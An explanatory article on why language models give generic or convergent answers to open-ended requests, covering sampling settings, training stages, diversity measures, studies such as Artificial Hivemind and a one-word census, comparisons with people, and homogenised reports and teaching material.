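# Why language models give generic answers to open-ended questions, and how training data shapes what counts as good output

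## What a default answer is and how a language model produces one

A language model is a program that continues text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that developers have trained further so that the continuation reads as a reply to the user. Some requests, such as one for the number of atoms in a given weight of sulfur, have one right answer. Others have many acceptable answers, yet different assistants can give much the same reply.

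In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent 105 models the request "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", in most cases eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the replies, although hundreds of other familiar trees would have been valid. Oak is a fine answer, but such close agreement is odd among models from more than twenty developers.

### Open-ended questions, success criteria and defaults

An open-ended question is a request that many different answers would satisfy. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gathered about 26,000 of them from logs of real conversations, using a language model to sort requests by whether one answer or several would be valid. "Write a sentence where the last word is 'apple'" and "Give me a tip for managing a team of coworkers" both counted as open-ended. Yes/no questions and questions of fact did not, and neither did some writing tasks,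 such as an email thanking Kathy for her quick reply and confirming that her invoice has arrived. The wording of that email can vary, but the request fixes what it has to contain. The distinction isn't always clear. When Jiang and colleagues asked three people how many reasonable answers a single request allowed, the estimates for one request ranged from fewer than three to more than twenty.

Success criteria are what an answer must achieve, for whom, and how that will be judged. The request for a management tip has none. Suppose the person adds that she is a new head nurse, that her night staff keep swapping shifts without telling her, and that she will judge the tip by whether they keep to next month's rota. The question is still open-ended because many answers would work, but "communicate openly with your team" is now a weak one.

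A default answer is the answer a model gives when the request does not settle which one is wanted. It can be a single word, such as "oak" when asked to name a tree, or the angle or storyline that organises a longer text. According to Tom's Guide's *12 AI models were asked what they really think about humans*, the website ModelCompare asked twelve recent models for their most controversial opinion about people, and 29 of the 35 replies complained, in different words, that people care more about belonging to a group than about the truth. The test was informal, and the testers sorted the replies by hand. A storyline can be a default too. If someone pastes in a quarter's sales figures and asks for a report, the model might describe steady progress in a challenging market, with opportunities ahead. Every figure in the report may be correct, but the same story would fit almost any other set of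 figures.

### Three different claims about sameness

People who complain that assistants all sound alike may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

A single model may repeat itself, which a researcher can test by sending it the same request many times, each time in a fresh conversation. TechRadar's *I found one prompt that can make Gemini, ChatGPT, and Claude think* describes a request for a question that nobody had ever asked the assistant. Two separate Gemini replies both involved a Furby, a talking toy from the 1990s, while ChatGPT and Claude gave unrelated answers. Two replies prove little, but they illustrate a habit specific to one model. Parikh reports a stronger example, in which Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese in all eight runs, while the other models usually named cheddar.

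Different models may also agree with one another. Measuring this requires answers from many models, and agreement between models and repetition within a model can each occur without the other. If ten models each always name one tree, and each names a different tree, every model repeats itself perfectly but no two agree. If ten models instead each name oak, maple and willow a third of the time, none is especially repetitive, but asking a second model adds no more than asking the same model again. The usual word for the concentration of answers on a few of the many possible ones is "convergence". It covers both repetition within a model and agreement between models, so it matters which of them a given study measured.

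The shared answer may be the one most typical of the web, but only a comparison with actual text can establish that. Models could agree for other reasons, for instance because developers trained some of them on the output of others, or because similar judges graded them all. When Parikh asked models simply to pick a word, they most often chose "serendipity", which is not one of the more common words in English.

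### Next-token prediction and sampling

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. The surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. This repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end of the reply. Because each prediction depends on the tokens already drawn, an early draw can affect much of what follows. For example, a reply that opens with "time is a river" is more likely to go on to mention currents and banks than clocks.

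Several settings alter the draw. The best known is temperature, written T. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

At T = 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. If these are 0.6 for oak, 0.3 for maple and 0.1 for willow, lowering T to 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and raising it to 2 flattens them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At T = 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

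With top-p, the software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group at the top whose probabilities add up to at least p, and draws only from that group. In the example, a p of 0.9 keeps oak and maple, with chances of two thirds and one third, and excludes willow. A newer setting, min-p, drops every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top token's. At a min-p of 0.1, the cut-off in the example is 0.06, so all three trees remain.

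These settings have little effect when one token already has nearly all the probability. If oak has a probability of 0.99 and maple 0.01, a temperature of 2 still leaves oak at about 0.91. Much higher temperatures would produce maple more often, but in a longer reply they would also produce tokens that make no sense.

Outsiders often don't know which settings commercial assistants use. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) lists the default settings of the services it called in September 2026 as unknown, because the providers do not disclose them. Requesting a particular setting does not always solve this. When Parikh requested temperature zero, the spread of answers from 47 of the 105 models did not change. A study of such a model measures the combined effect of the model and whatever its provider does when sampling from it.

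### The training stages

The probabilities come from training, in which a program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its scores. Developers train the model in stages, usually in the order below, though they sometimes mix or repeat them.

**Pretraining** uses an enormous body of text, much of it web pages that have usually passed a quality filter, a program that decides which pages enter the training data. At every position in the text, the model assigns probabilities to the next token and receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If 30% of writers continue a given context with "oak" and 20% with "maple", the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities are exactly 30% and 20%. Text prediction therefore pushes a model to match the full spread of what people write, including rare answers.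 If a model trained this way still gives "oak" nearly every time at a temperature of 1, then either the training text was already that lopsided in that context, the model learned the spread badly, or something later narrowed it.

Pretraining produces a base model, which predicts text but does not reliably answer requests. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) includes the output of Llama-3-8B, a base model from 2024, for the request "Name one reputed job". The model produced a rambling anecdote about a newspaper and a film actress, then more instructions of the same kind with answers attached. This is plausible enough as a continuation of a web page. The later stages that turn a base model into an assistant are called post-training.

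**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** applies the same penalty to different text. The model now learns from example requests paired with answers to imitate. These datasets can be very large. By Parikh's count, the one for OLMo, a family of openly published models, has 2.15 million examples. People write some of the answers, and other language models generate many of them. The model still learns to match the spread of its training text, but the spread of these answers may be much narrower than that of the web. A model trained on another model's answers can also pick up its defaults.

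**Preference optimisation** learns from comparisons. Judges, who may be people or other models, see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In the classic version developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a number r such that answer A beats answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

They then adjust the assistant so that its answers earn higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from the model they started from. The ideal result gives each answer y a probability proportional to

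π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β),

where π₀ is the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. A small case shows what this does. Let the starting model give two answers half the time each, and let judges prefer the first in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. With β at 1 the assistant ends up giving the first answer 73% of the time. With β at 0.5 it is 88%, and with β at 0.1 it is practically always. A moderate preference among judges can become a near-certainty in the output, depending on a number that the developer picks. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same target but works straight from the pairs, without a separate reward model.

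**Reinforcement learning** lets the model write many attempts at a task, scores each one, and raises the probability of the attempts that scored well. A checker can score mathematics or programming, but there is no checker for a good metaphor or a good report, so those scores have to come from a reward model or a language model acting as judge. The classic version of preference optimisation also works this way, which is why it has the older name "reinforcement learning from human feedback", or RLHF. Repeating one high-scoring answer satisfies an objective made only of scores as well as giving fifty different ones does, which is not true of text prediction. Any pressure towards variety has to come from a term that developers add, such as the drift penalty above.

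### Measuring how varied a set of answers is

The simplest measure is the modal share, which is the fraction of answers in a set that match the most common one, called the modal answer. If eight of ten replies are "oak", one is "maple" and one is "willow", the modal share is 0.8.

Modal share ignores how the remaining answers are distributed. Entropy takes them into account. With pᵢ as the share of answer i,

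H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

and for the ten replies H = 0.8 × 0.223 + 2 × (0.1 × 2.303) ≈ 0.64. That number means little on its own, so researchers often report its exponential, the effective number of answers: how many equally common answers would be as varied as the observed set. Here it is exp(0.64) ≈ 1.9. Ten identical replies would give 1, and ten different ones 10.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, advise reading the effective number together with the top share, and the example shows why. Five oaks and five maples have an effective number of exactly 2, almost the same as the set with eight oaks. But the top share is 0.5 in the first set, where two answers are tied, and 0.8 in the second, where oak is the clear favourite and only a few answers differ.

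A related measure, surprisal, compares a single model with the others. An answer's surprisal is −log₂ of its share among the other models' answers, so an answer that makes up half of them scores 1 bit and one that makes up a quarter scores 2 bits. A model's score is its average surprisal over many questions.

All these measures require someone to decide when two answers count as the same. With one-word replies this is nearly trivial. With paragraphs it isn't, and many studies turn to embeddings instead. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar content tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

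a·b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Averaged over all pairs in a set of replies, it gives one figure for how alike they are.

Embeddings capture topic, length and layout as well as the idea. In a pilot for his study, Parikh tried an embedding measure on free-form replies, and one model stood out as the most unusual, but only because its replies were wordy and formatted differently. Embeddings are at least as likely to make the opposite error and score different ideas as similar. Two metaphors about time will score as fairly similar even when one is about a river and the other about a pickpocket, because they share a subject and a form. A similarity of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline, which is the similarity we would expect if the answers were not unusually alike. Replies to unrelated requests give a very low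 baseline, while different ideas in reply to the same request give a much higher one. People's answers to the same request would be a better baseline still, but someone has to collect them.

### The competing explanations

One explanation for default answers is that models reproduce the answers and framings that dominate the web pages developers collect and select. Another is that people and reward models rate familiar text above equally good unfamiliar text, and preference optimisation then amplifies this bias. A third is that the user hasn't specified what a good answer would have to achieve, so a safe, general reply is reasonable. Schaeffer and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that the best-known evidence does not establish a collapse of ideas across models, since much of the measured similarity would appear among any answers to the same request.

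## How far language models converge on the same answers

The best-known evidence that different models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, which won one of the four best-paper awards at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Schaeffer and colleagues have since reanalysed that evidence.

### Real requests and the time metaphor

Jiang and colleagues built Infinity-Chat, a dataset of open-ended requests, from WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations. Of 37,426 short, harmless English messages to GPT-4, 26,070 counted as open-ended. About 58% of these ask for creative writing and about 15% ask for ideas, though a request can belong to more than one category.

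The main test used 100 requests that people had checked by hand. Each request went to every model 50 times, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The study covered more than 70 models and describes 25 in detail. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Pairs of replies drawn at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When two different models answered the same request, the average similarity between their replies was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the models.

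Some of the overlap is visible without comparing embeddings. Asked for two or three sentences about a line of slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth. The Qwen models come from one developer, so the match may only reflect shared training. The overlap between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o is harder to explain by shared training, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

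Researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. To plot the embeddings of the replies, they reduced them to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most. The 1,250 replies formed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### One dominant metaphor and a long tail

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this test in 2026 with 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They asked for metaphors about time and eleven other topics chosen in advance, and collected 9,000 replies. Jiang and colleagues also gave them 2,150 of the original replies about time, from 43 openly available models, so that Schaeffer's group could check its conclusions against both sets.

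The plot's two directions account for about a third of the variation among the new replies about time and less than a fifth among the original ones, so groups that are far apart in other directions can overlap in the plot. Three clustering methods, which look for groups in many more dimensions, found between 4 and 52 groups per topic in the new replies. In the original replies about time, they found 4, 5 or more than 40, depending on the method. With coarse enough settings, two of the three methods find exactly two groups in the original replies. Cluster counts are therefore weak evidence of how the replies are grouped, because they depend more on the method and its settings than on the replies.

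Reading the replies gives better evidence. A language model, Claude Fable 5, recorded what each reply in both sets compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new replies and 90.2% of the original ones. The weaver, supposedly the centre of the second group, appeared in 13.6% of the new replies, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In the original replies, weaving appeared in only 3.3%, and a thief was slightly more common. The many rarer comparisons included trains, glaciers and candles. A separate instance of a language model, given only the text, relabelled 100 replies from each set. For all 100 of the new replies and 98 of the original ones, its labels matched Claude Fable 5's on whether a river was present.

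Some replies use less common metaphors, but many of these come from a few models. In 132 of the 750 new replies, the model offered several metaphors instead of one, and all 132 came from five of the 15 models. Among the 617 replies with a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river and 5.2% used the pickpocket, the next most common choice. The effective number of answers was 1.86. In the original replies, one model similarly answered with long brainstorming lists, and 66 of the 144 comparisons appear only in those lists.

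The correction makes this example look more lopsided than the original description did. Two clusters would suggest two fairly common metaphors, but in the labelled replies one metaphor is far more common than any other. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the replies are concentrated. They care about the shape of the distribution because the rarer metaphors already appear in reply to the plain request, which makes it more plausible that rewording the request could elicit them without retraining. They did not test whether every model has the same tail of rarer answers.

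Replies about time are also unusually uniform. Claude Fable 5 separately sorted samples of 100 replies per topic by their main idea. The most common idea took about 70% of the replies about change and about time, but only 42% for travel and 23% for nature. The average across all twelve topics was 39%, or 48% excluding replies that Claude could not assign to an idea. That is still a lot of repetition from 15 models that were free to choose any metaphor, but it is far below 80 or 90%, so generalising from the river metaphor for time would overestimate how alike the answers usually are.

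### A stricter baseline for similarity

The other main objection is that Jiang and colleagues compare their similarity scores with a very low baseline, the similarity between replies to unrelated requests. An unrelated pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and an answer about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. They themselves describe the low figure as a reference for the scale, "not a matched baseline".

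For a stricter baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues searched the original replies for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. Claude Fable 5 sorted 100 replies to each of 15 requests by core idea, and a clustering algorithm sorted replies to 50 requests. The clustering is partly circular, because it groups replies using the same embeddings whose similarity the researchers then measure, but the two methods gave similar results.

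| Pairs of replies | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | about 0.11 | – | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by a language model) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different groups (sorted by clustering) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, as Jiang and colleagues reported | – | 81% | 61% |

Between 20 and 32% of the pairs with different ideas pass the 0.8 threshold. The embeddings carry limited information about ideas. When one pair of replies that share an idea is compared with one pair that don't, the pair that shares an idea has the higher similarity about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

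The gap between the last row and the two above it remains. Replies to the same request score above 0.8 about two to three times as often as replies that express different ideas, so some of the measured similarity seems to come from repeated ideas.

The ratio is only rough because the 61% comes from Jiang and colleagues' test of repetition within single models, run with min-p sampling at a high temperature, while the pairs with different ideas come from the pooled replies of 43 models. It is also unclear whether 61% is a share of individual pairs, as Jiang and colleagues write, or a share of per-request averages, which they count in the rest of that analysis. Either way, it is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they agree with each other. For agreement between models, the closest comparison is between their averages of 0.71 to 0.82 and the median of 0.70 to 0.72 for different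 ideas. The lowest averages are no higher than this baseline, and the highest exceed it by about 0.1. This comparison is also only suggestive, because the two sets of figures cover different models and requests.

Jiang and colleagues also used a measure that does not depend on a threshold. For each request, they pooled all 1,250 replies from the 25 models, picked out the 50 that were most alike, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. If each model's replies were similar only to one another, the count would be one. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the replies carried no trace of which model wrote them, the 50 would be like a random draw. Each model would then have a probability of about 0.875 of having at least one reply among them, and the expected count would be 25 × 0.875 ≈ 21.9. Eight is between these extremes, somewhat nearer the lower one.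 It is hard to say whether eight is a lot without knowing what the count would be for 25 independent writers.

Neither study includes people's answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three requests and paid online participants, but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The lack of a human comparison matters especially for the river metaphor, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus and a group of human writers might favour it too.

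### A census of one-word answers

One-word answers avoid most of these problems. Parikh's census covers 96 categories, with requests such as "Name a tree." Each request started a new conversation with no other instructions. A script standardized capitalization, plurals and spelling, then counted identical words. The October 2026 version contains 78,348 usable answers from 105 models.

In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of all replies. The Sahara made up 99% of the deserts and quartz 98% of the minerals, both above oak's 95%. Answers varied much more in other categories. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58% of replies, and for a virtue, the most common answer, honesty, reached only 23%. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" in 46% of 816 replies, and "apple" came second with about 5%.

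Some of the headline figures are unsurprising, since a person asked to name a mountain may well say Everest. The convergence on "serendipity" is harder to explain, because no category made it the obvious example and the models could have chosen any English word. Small or obsolete models don't account for the convergence either, since the 87 models from the major developers had a higher average modal share (64%) than the other 18 (56%).

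When models in the census didn't give the favourite answer, they mostly gave the same alternative. Tesla made up 95% of the answers naming an inventor other than Edison, mustard 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, broccoli 83% of the vegetables other than carrots, and mango 77% of the fruits other than apples. Some of these percentages are based on few answers, because most models gave the favourite. Still, they suggest that someone who rejects the first answer and asks other assistants for an alternative will often get the same one from each.

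Models differ in how closely their answers match those of other models. On the surprisal measure, where each extra bit means the other models would give the answer half as often, scores range from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small open model. Models tuned by hobbyists or built for role play average 2.50, compared with 1.54 for those from the leading American developers. Some of the unusual models score high only because they choose tokens more randomly. WizardLM-2, for instance, drops from 3.04 bits to 0.94 when it always takes its most probable token.

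Common ancestry explains some of the agreement. Of the 93 models that have a relative in the census, 56 have rare answers that most resemble a relative's, compared with about 43 in Parikh's simulation of unrelated choices. Ancestry doesn't account for most of the agreement, since "oak" and "hammer" dominate across nearly all families.

### Changes from one release to the next

Parikh compared the old and new models in the census and found that answers had become more alike in four of the six largest families. GPT models fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Gemini models fell from 2.11 for 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for 3.6 Flash. Grok and Qwen also moved towards the common answers, while DeepSeek moved back and forth.

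Claude's scores also fell at first, from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, the lowest in the census. Some later releases scored higher, with Opus 5 at 1.67, Fable 5 at 1.76 and Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98. But Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 stayed low, between 1.19 and 1.35.

The evidence for an overall decline in surprisal is limited. Across the six families, the correlation between release order and surprisal is −0.27, where −1 would mean that every release was more conventional than the one before. But the sequences mix large flagship models with small, cheap ones. When Parikh compared flagships only with flagships and small models only with small ones, the correlation shrank to −0.12, and random orderings produce a value at least that far from zero 42% of the time. Leaving out Claude strengthens it to −0.40, but Parikh made that exclusion after seeing the results and treats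 it as exploratory.

The large number of recent models in the census does not seem to explain why they look typical. When Parikh scored everything against equal numbers of models from three periods, the ranking hardly changed. The results for metaphors show a similar pattern in whole sentences. For the mostly newer models that Schaeffer and colleagues used, the average similarity between one model's replies to the same request was 0.805, in line with what Jiang and colleagues had found for earlier models. There is no sign that developers have fixed the problem, and no good evidence that answers are generally becoming more alike.

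### How people compare

The human figures in the census come from a long-running psychology experiment in which students hear the name of a category and list as many members as they can. Parikh took the first item on each student's list from a set of norms published by Van Overschelde and colleagues about twenty years ago, and found 20 categories that matched his own. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' replies and 36% of the students'. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. For trees, 31% of the students listed oak first.

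The answers that people give second have almost vanished. Orange was the first fruit on 14% of the students' lists, but it appears only three times in 828 model replies. Tomato was the first vegetable for 11% of students and 0.2% of the model replies. (A model might leave out the tomato because it is botanically a fruit, but oranges have no such excuse.)

The students agreed with one another more than the models did in the two remaining categories, occupations and countries, though the difference for occupations was negligible. For countries, 66% of the students named the United States, where they lived, while the models named it twice in 820 replies and spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others. The students therefore agreed partly because of what they had in common. Respondents from twenty countries would presumably have given far more varied answers, and Parikh expects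 a broader sample to vary more in other categories too.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The students were starting a list, while the models were giving their only answer. The 20 categories also favour ones with an obvious typical member, so the models' 69% is higher than the census's median of 58%. Wording matters too. "Name a gemstone" produced diamond in 30% of model replies, but "a precious stone", the phrase in the norms, produced it in 88%. Parikh reran the six categories whose wording differed on 44 of the models, using the phrasing from the norms. That removes the mismatch, but the 58-point gap suggests that the share of replies giving the most common answer in any single category can depend heavily on wording.

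Each student counts once in this comparison, while a model that repeats "oak" eight times counts eight times. Giving every model a single vote, for its most frequent answer, largely removes this weakness and slightly widens the gap between models and students. In the 14 categories with complete human data, the top answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. Nearly all the models' votes (92%) went to answers that at least one student had given, but the two groups had the same most common answer in only five of the 14 categories.

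Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, made the same comparison using psychologists' tests of creativity. They gave 102 people and seven models, each from a different developer, three tasks: list creative uses for an everyday object such as a fork, write a chain of up to 20 words in which each follows from the last, and name ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. They scored each answer for originality and measured how much the answers within each group differed, as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The models date from 2024, so the results are evidence about an earlier generation.

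Individually the models did about as well as the people. They scored slightly higher for originality on two tasks and slightly lower on the word chains. As a group they were much less varied:

| Task | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Uses for an object, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 |
| Word chain | 0.534 | 0.835 |
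| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The second row includes only one-word answers, to check whether models merely phrase things alike. The gap between people and models falls by about half, from 0.279 to 0.142, but is still large. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from form, or from the longer answers that were removed. On the full task, a system prompt that asked for answers as bold and original as possible and promised a $200 reward raised the models' distance from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for people.

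To check whether their online participants had secretly used language models, Wenger and Kenett compared the participants' answers with data that earlier researchers had collected in person, and found roughly the same variety. The main limitation is the small number of models, since seven models make only 21 pairs. Five Llama models, all from one developer, differed from one another on average about as much as the unrelated models did, which fits the census's finding that a shared developer accounts for only part of the agreement.

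*A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (2025) found a much smaller difference. In that study, 24 people and 24 models invented words and metaphors. The models scored higher on most tasks, and the people's uniqueness scores were only slightly less homogeneous. This result contradicts the other studies less directly than it first appears to, because two writers can get the same uniqueness score for inventions that have nothing in common.

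### From single words to prose

The one-word census gives the firmest numbers in this debate because it leaves out nearly everything that people use assistants for. The demand for a single word might have caused some of the agreement, so Parikh repeated the requests without it and recorded the first answer in each longer reply. Strong favourites mostly remained the most common answers. Oak was the first answer in 95% of the longer replies, compared with 94% of the one-word replies in the same test. Rose fell from 93% to 85%, and blue from 81% to 77%.

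The order of the models shifted a good deal between one-word answers and free replies. How unusual a model was in one format had a correlation of 0.58 with how unusual it was in the other, so the census is a poor guide to which assistant will write the least predictable prose. In categories of people, the instruction to answer in one word also favoured anyone known by a single name. Picasso was the most common painter in one-word answers, but Vincent van Gogh came first in the longer replies.

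Asking for a metaphor is a little closer to real writing than asking for the name of a tree, but in both cases the model has to commit early to one of many options. The results look similar. Depending on the subject, the most common metaphor makes up anywhere from a quarter of the answers to nearly all of them. It seems reasonable to expect the same wherever a longer text depends on one early choice, such as a character's name or the example that opens an explanation.

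Two replies that use the same metaphor can still differ. Schaeffer and colleagues recorded what each reply said about time as well as what it compared time to. The river replies contained 49 different points, for example that no moment can be kept, and they were about as varied as 15 equally common points would be. A count of metaphors treats all of those replies as identical. Two texts with different metaphors may also have the same structure, tone and moral, which no count of single words or metaphors will detect. Real requests tend to include details, and none of these tests shows whether details make the answers more varied. Finding out whether every model would tell the same story about a given set of sales figures would require comparing whole reports.

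## Generic framings in reports, feedback, stories and web pages

Longer answers leave more room for different wording, so two texts can share almost no sentences and still make the same points in the same order. People often mean this when they call a report or web page generic.

### A default report on a table of figures

Suppose a company that sells coffee by subscription has had the following year. The company and its figures are invented.

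| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (£ thousands) | 660 | 699 | 714 | 752 |
| New subscribers | 3,000 | 2,600 | 2,200 | 1,800 |
| Cancellations | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,700 | 2,100 |
| Subscribers at end of quarter | 22,000 | 23,300 | 23,800 | 23,500 |

Someone pastes the table into an assistant and types "write something about these numbers". The left column below is an invented example of a typical reply. The right column shows whether each sentence would also fit a different year, in which new subscribers rise from 1,800 to 3,000 and cancellations fall from 2,100 to 1,000.

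| Sentence in the reply | If the figures changed |
|---|---|
| Revenue grew steadily over the year, from £660,000 in the first quarter to £752,000 in the fourth. | Needs new figures |
| New subscribers fell from 3,000 to 1,800, while cancellations rose from 1,000 to 2,100. | False |
| The company ended the year with 23,500 subscribers. | Needs a new figure |
| Overall, these results reflect a resilient business in a competitive market. | Survives |
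| Customer retention will remain an important area of focus. | Survives |
| With continued investment in the customer experience, the company is well placed for sustainable growth. | Survives |

The sentences that depend on the table only repeat it, and the sentences that interpret it would suit almost any company.

The reply also leaves out the most interesting thing in the table. In the fourth quarter, more people cancelled than joined for the first time, but revenue still rose because average revenue per subscriber went up to £32, from £30 in each of the first three quarters. At £30, revenue would have fallen from £714,000 to £705,000. Perhaps the company raised its prices and drove people away, although cancellations were already rising before that. The user didn't ask for any of this, but if she had said she was deciding whether to keep a price rise, she could reasonably have expected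 it.

### Evidence from reports and charts

There is little direct evidence that models write about data in this way. No published study appears to have given many models the same table and measured whether they produced the same narrative. The closest research covers only parts of the pattern.

One generic framing is to restate the material in its original order. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares summaries by people and models across five datasets. The models followed the source's order more closely in all five, while people were more willing to rearrange the material to suit an argument. A model that did the same with a table would go through it row by row.

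Framing also includes the choice of what to mention. *Write, Rank, or Rate* (2025) reported a test in which GPT-4o ranked possible takeaways from charts. For every type of chart, it put the large trend first much more often than people did, and it underrated small trends in line charts. "Revenue grew steadily" is a large trend, and the point where cancellations overtake new subscribers is a small one. But when the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate each takeaway separately, its answers partly matched people's, so the preference may depend on the task. These results also cover only one model, an old one from 2024.

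The coffee report also jumps from figures to a stock interpretation. *ChartFI* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) divides chart description into four levels: how the chart is built, its statistics, the patterns a reader would notice, and the context that explains them. A second-level description might give the peak in sales, while a fourth-level one might trace a fall in trade to a particular recession. The coffee report goes from the second level to something that sounds like the fourth, but it contains no knowledge of coffee or the company. Wang and colleagues criticise existing collections of chart descriptions for mostly listing facts without showing which ones matter. Their benchmark scores how accurate and insightful a description is, not whether several models would write the same one.

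*DataSage* (2025) gives an example of a stock interpretation that was wrong. AgentPoirot, a system that analyses business data, flagged a marketing campaign's low conversion rate as a problem, although the company had designed the campaign to build its brand over the long term. The comment would have been right for most campaigns. The example comes from the developers of a rival system, who had a reason to look for failures.

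*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at JPMorganChase, is the closest study to the coffee example. It compared professional analysts' reports on 25 large American companies with reports by four deep research agents, which are assistants that search the web and write long documents. GPT-5 scored the reports from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). One firm's analysts averaged 2.84 overall, and the agents averaged between 2.02 and 2.31. On analytical depth, which includes explaining causes and considering counterarguments, the analysts scored 3.73 and the agents 2.40 to 3.00. On comprehensiveness, which includes covering the indicators that matter in a company's sector, the analysts scored 2.73 and the agents 2.00 to 2.09.

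Lower scores for depth and coverage fit the complaint about generic reports, but they don't establish it. The agents date from 2025 and worked from a detailed outline that the researchers had extracted from the analysts' own reports, so the request was specific. GPT-5's scores agreed with those of human experts in 80% of paired comparisons, but the scores of two other models tested as judges agreed in only 54% and 31%. Depth scores also don't measure similarity. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) lists vague language and missing practical detail among the failures of such agents, but it doesn't measure similarity either.

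### The same form in different words

The evidence from teaching materials is better because researchers have compared what the texts do as well as how they are worded. For *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) collected 1,477 maths problems from a school curriculum and 3,021 comments that 61 experienced teachers had written on students' essays. They then asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to write the same kinds of material. The requests were detailed. Those for maths problems included the unit's learning objectives, and those for feedback included the assignment and the student's essay.

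To compare wording, they used Self-BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short runs of words the texts in a set share. The models' scores were 73 to 136% higher than the human score for maths problems and 45 to 98% higher for feedback. Similarity between embeddings was also higher, by 41 to 112% for maths problems and 27 to 50% for feedback. The researchers calculated these scores separately for each model, so the scores measure how much a model repeats itself.

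They then masked the details. In maths problems, they replaced names and numbers with labels such as "whole number". In feedback, they masked quotations from the essay and any suggested new wording. If a set of texts varies mainly in such details, masking should make the texts much more alike. For feedback, masking widened the gap in embedding similarity between models and teachers from 27–50% to 48–59%, which suggests that the models' comments varied mainly because the essays did.

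In the maths results, the models' problems were still more alike than the human ones after masking, but the gap in word overlap fell from 73–136% to about 25–56%, going by the paper's scores. It fell partly because the scale stops at 1 and some models were already near that limit, but also because much of the variety in the human problems came from names and numbers.

The clearest results are about the tasks the material gives students. Claude Sonnet 5 sorted the problems and comments into categories from educational research, and its labels matched manual labels in 88 to 96% of a sample.

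| What the material does | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Maths: asks for a calculation | 49% | 81% |
| Feedback: asks for a mechanical fix | 48% | 73% |
| Feedback: asks for more detail | 18% | 28% |
| Feedback: contains a direct correction | 25% | 56% |
| Feedback: contains a command | 47% | 73% |

The models used people's most common forms even more often than people do, and almost never used the rarer ones. About 96% of their maths problems asked students to calculate or construct something, such as a plot of given data. Fewer than 1% asked students to analyse someone's reasoning, for example by explaining why 4(x + 3) does not equal 4x + 3. In their comments on essays, the models were also less likely than teachers to ask students to connect ideas across the essay or to judge whether its tone suited the audience.

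When Tan and colleagues asked for 20 varied responses at once, the wording changed more than the tasks did. Word overlap in the two frontier models' responses fell by about a third. Calculation problems dropped from 81% to 64% of the total, but problems about analysing, connecting and creating remained almost as scarce. The vocabulary of problems that asked students to interpret something grew by 91%, yet these problems still made up less than 5% of the total. Fine-tuning two small models on the human material did not broaden the range of tasks either, since calculating and constructing still made up 96% of their acceptable maths problems.

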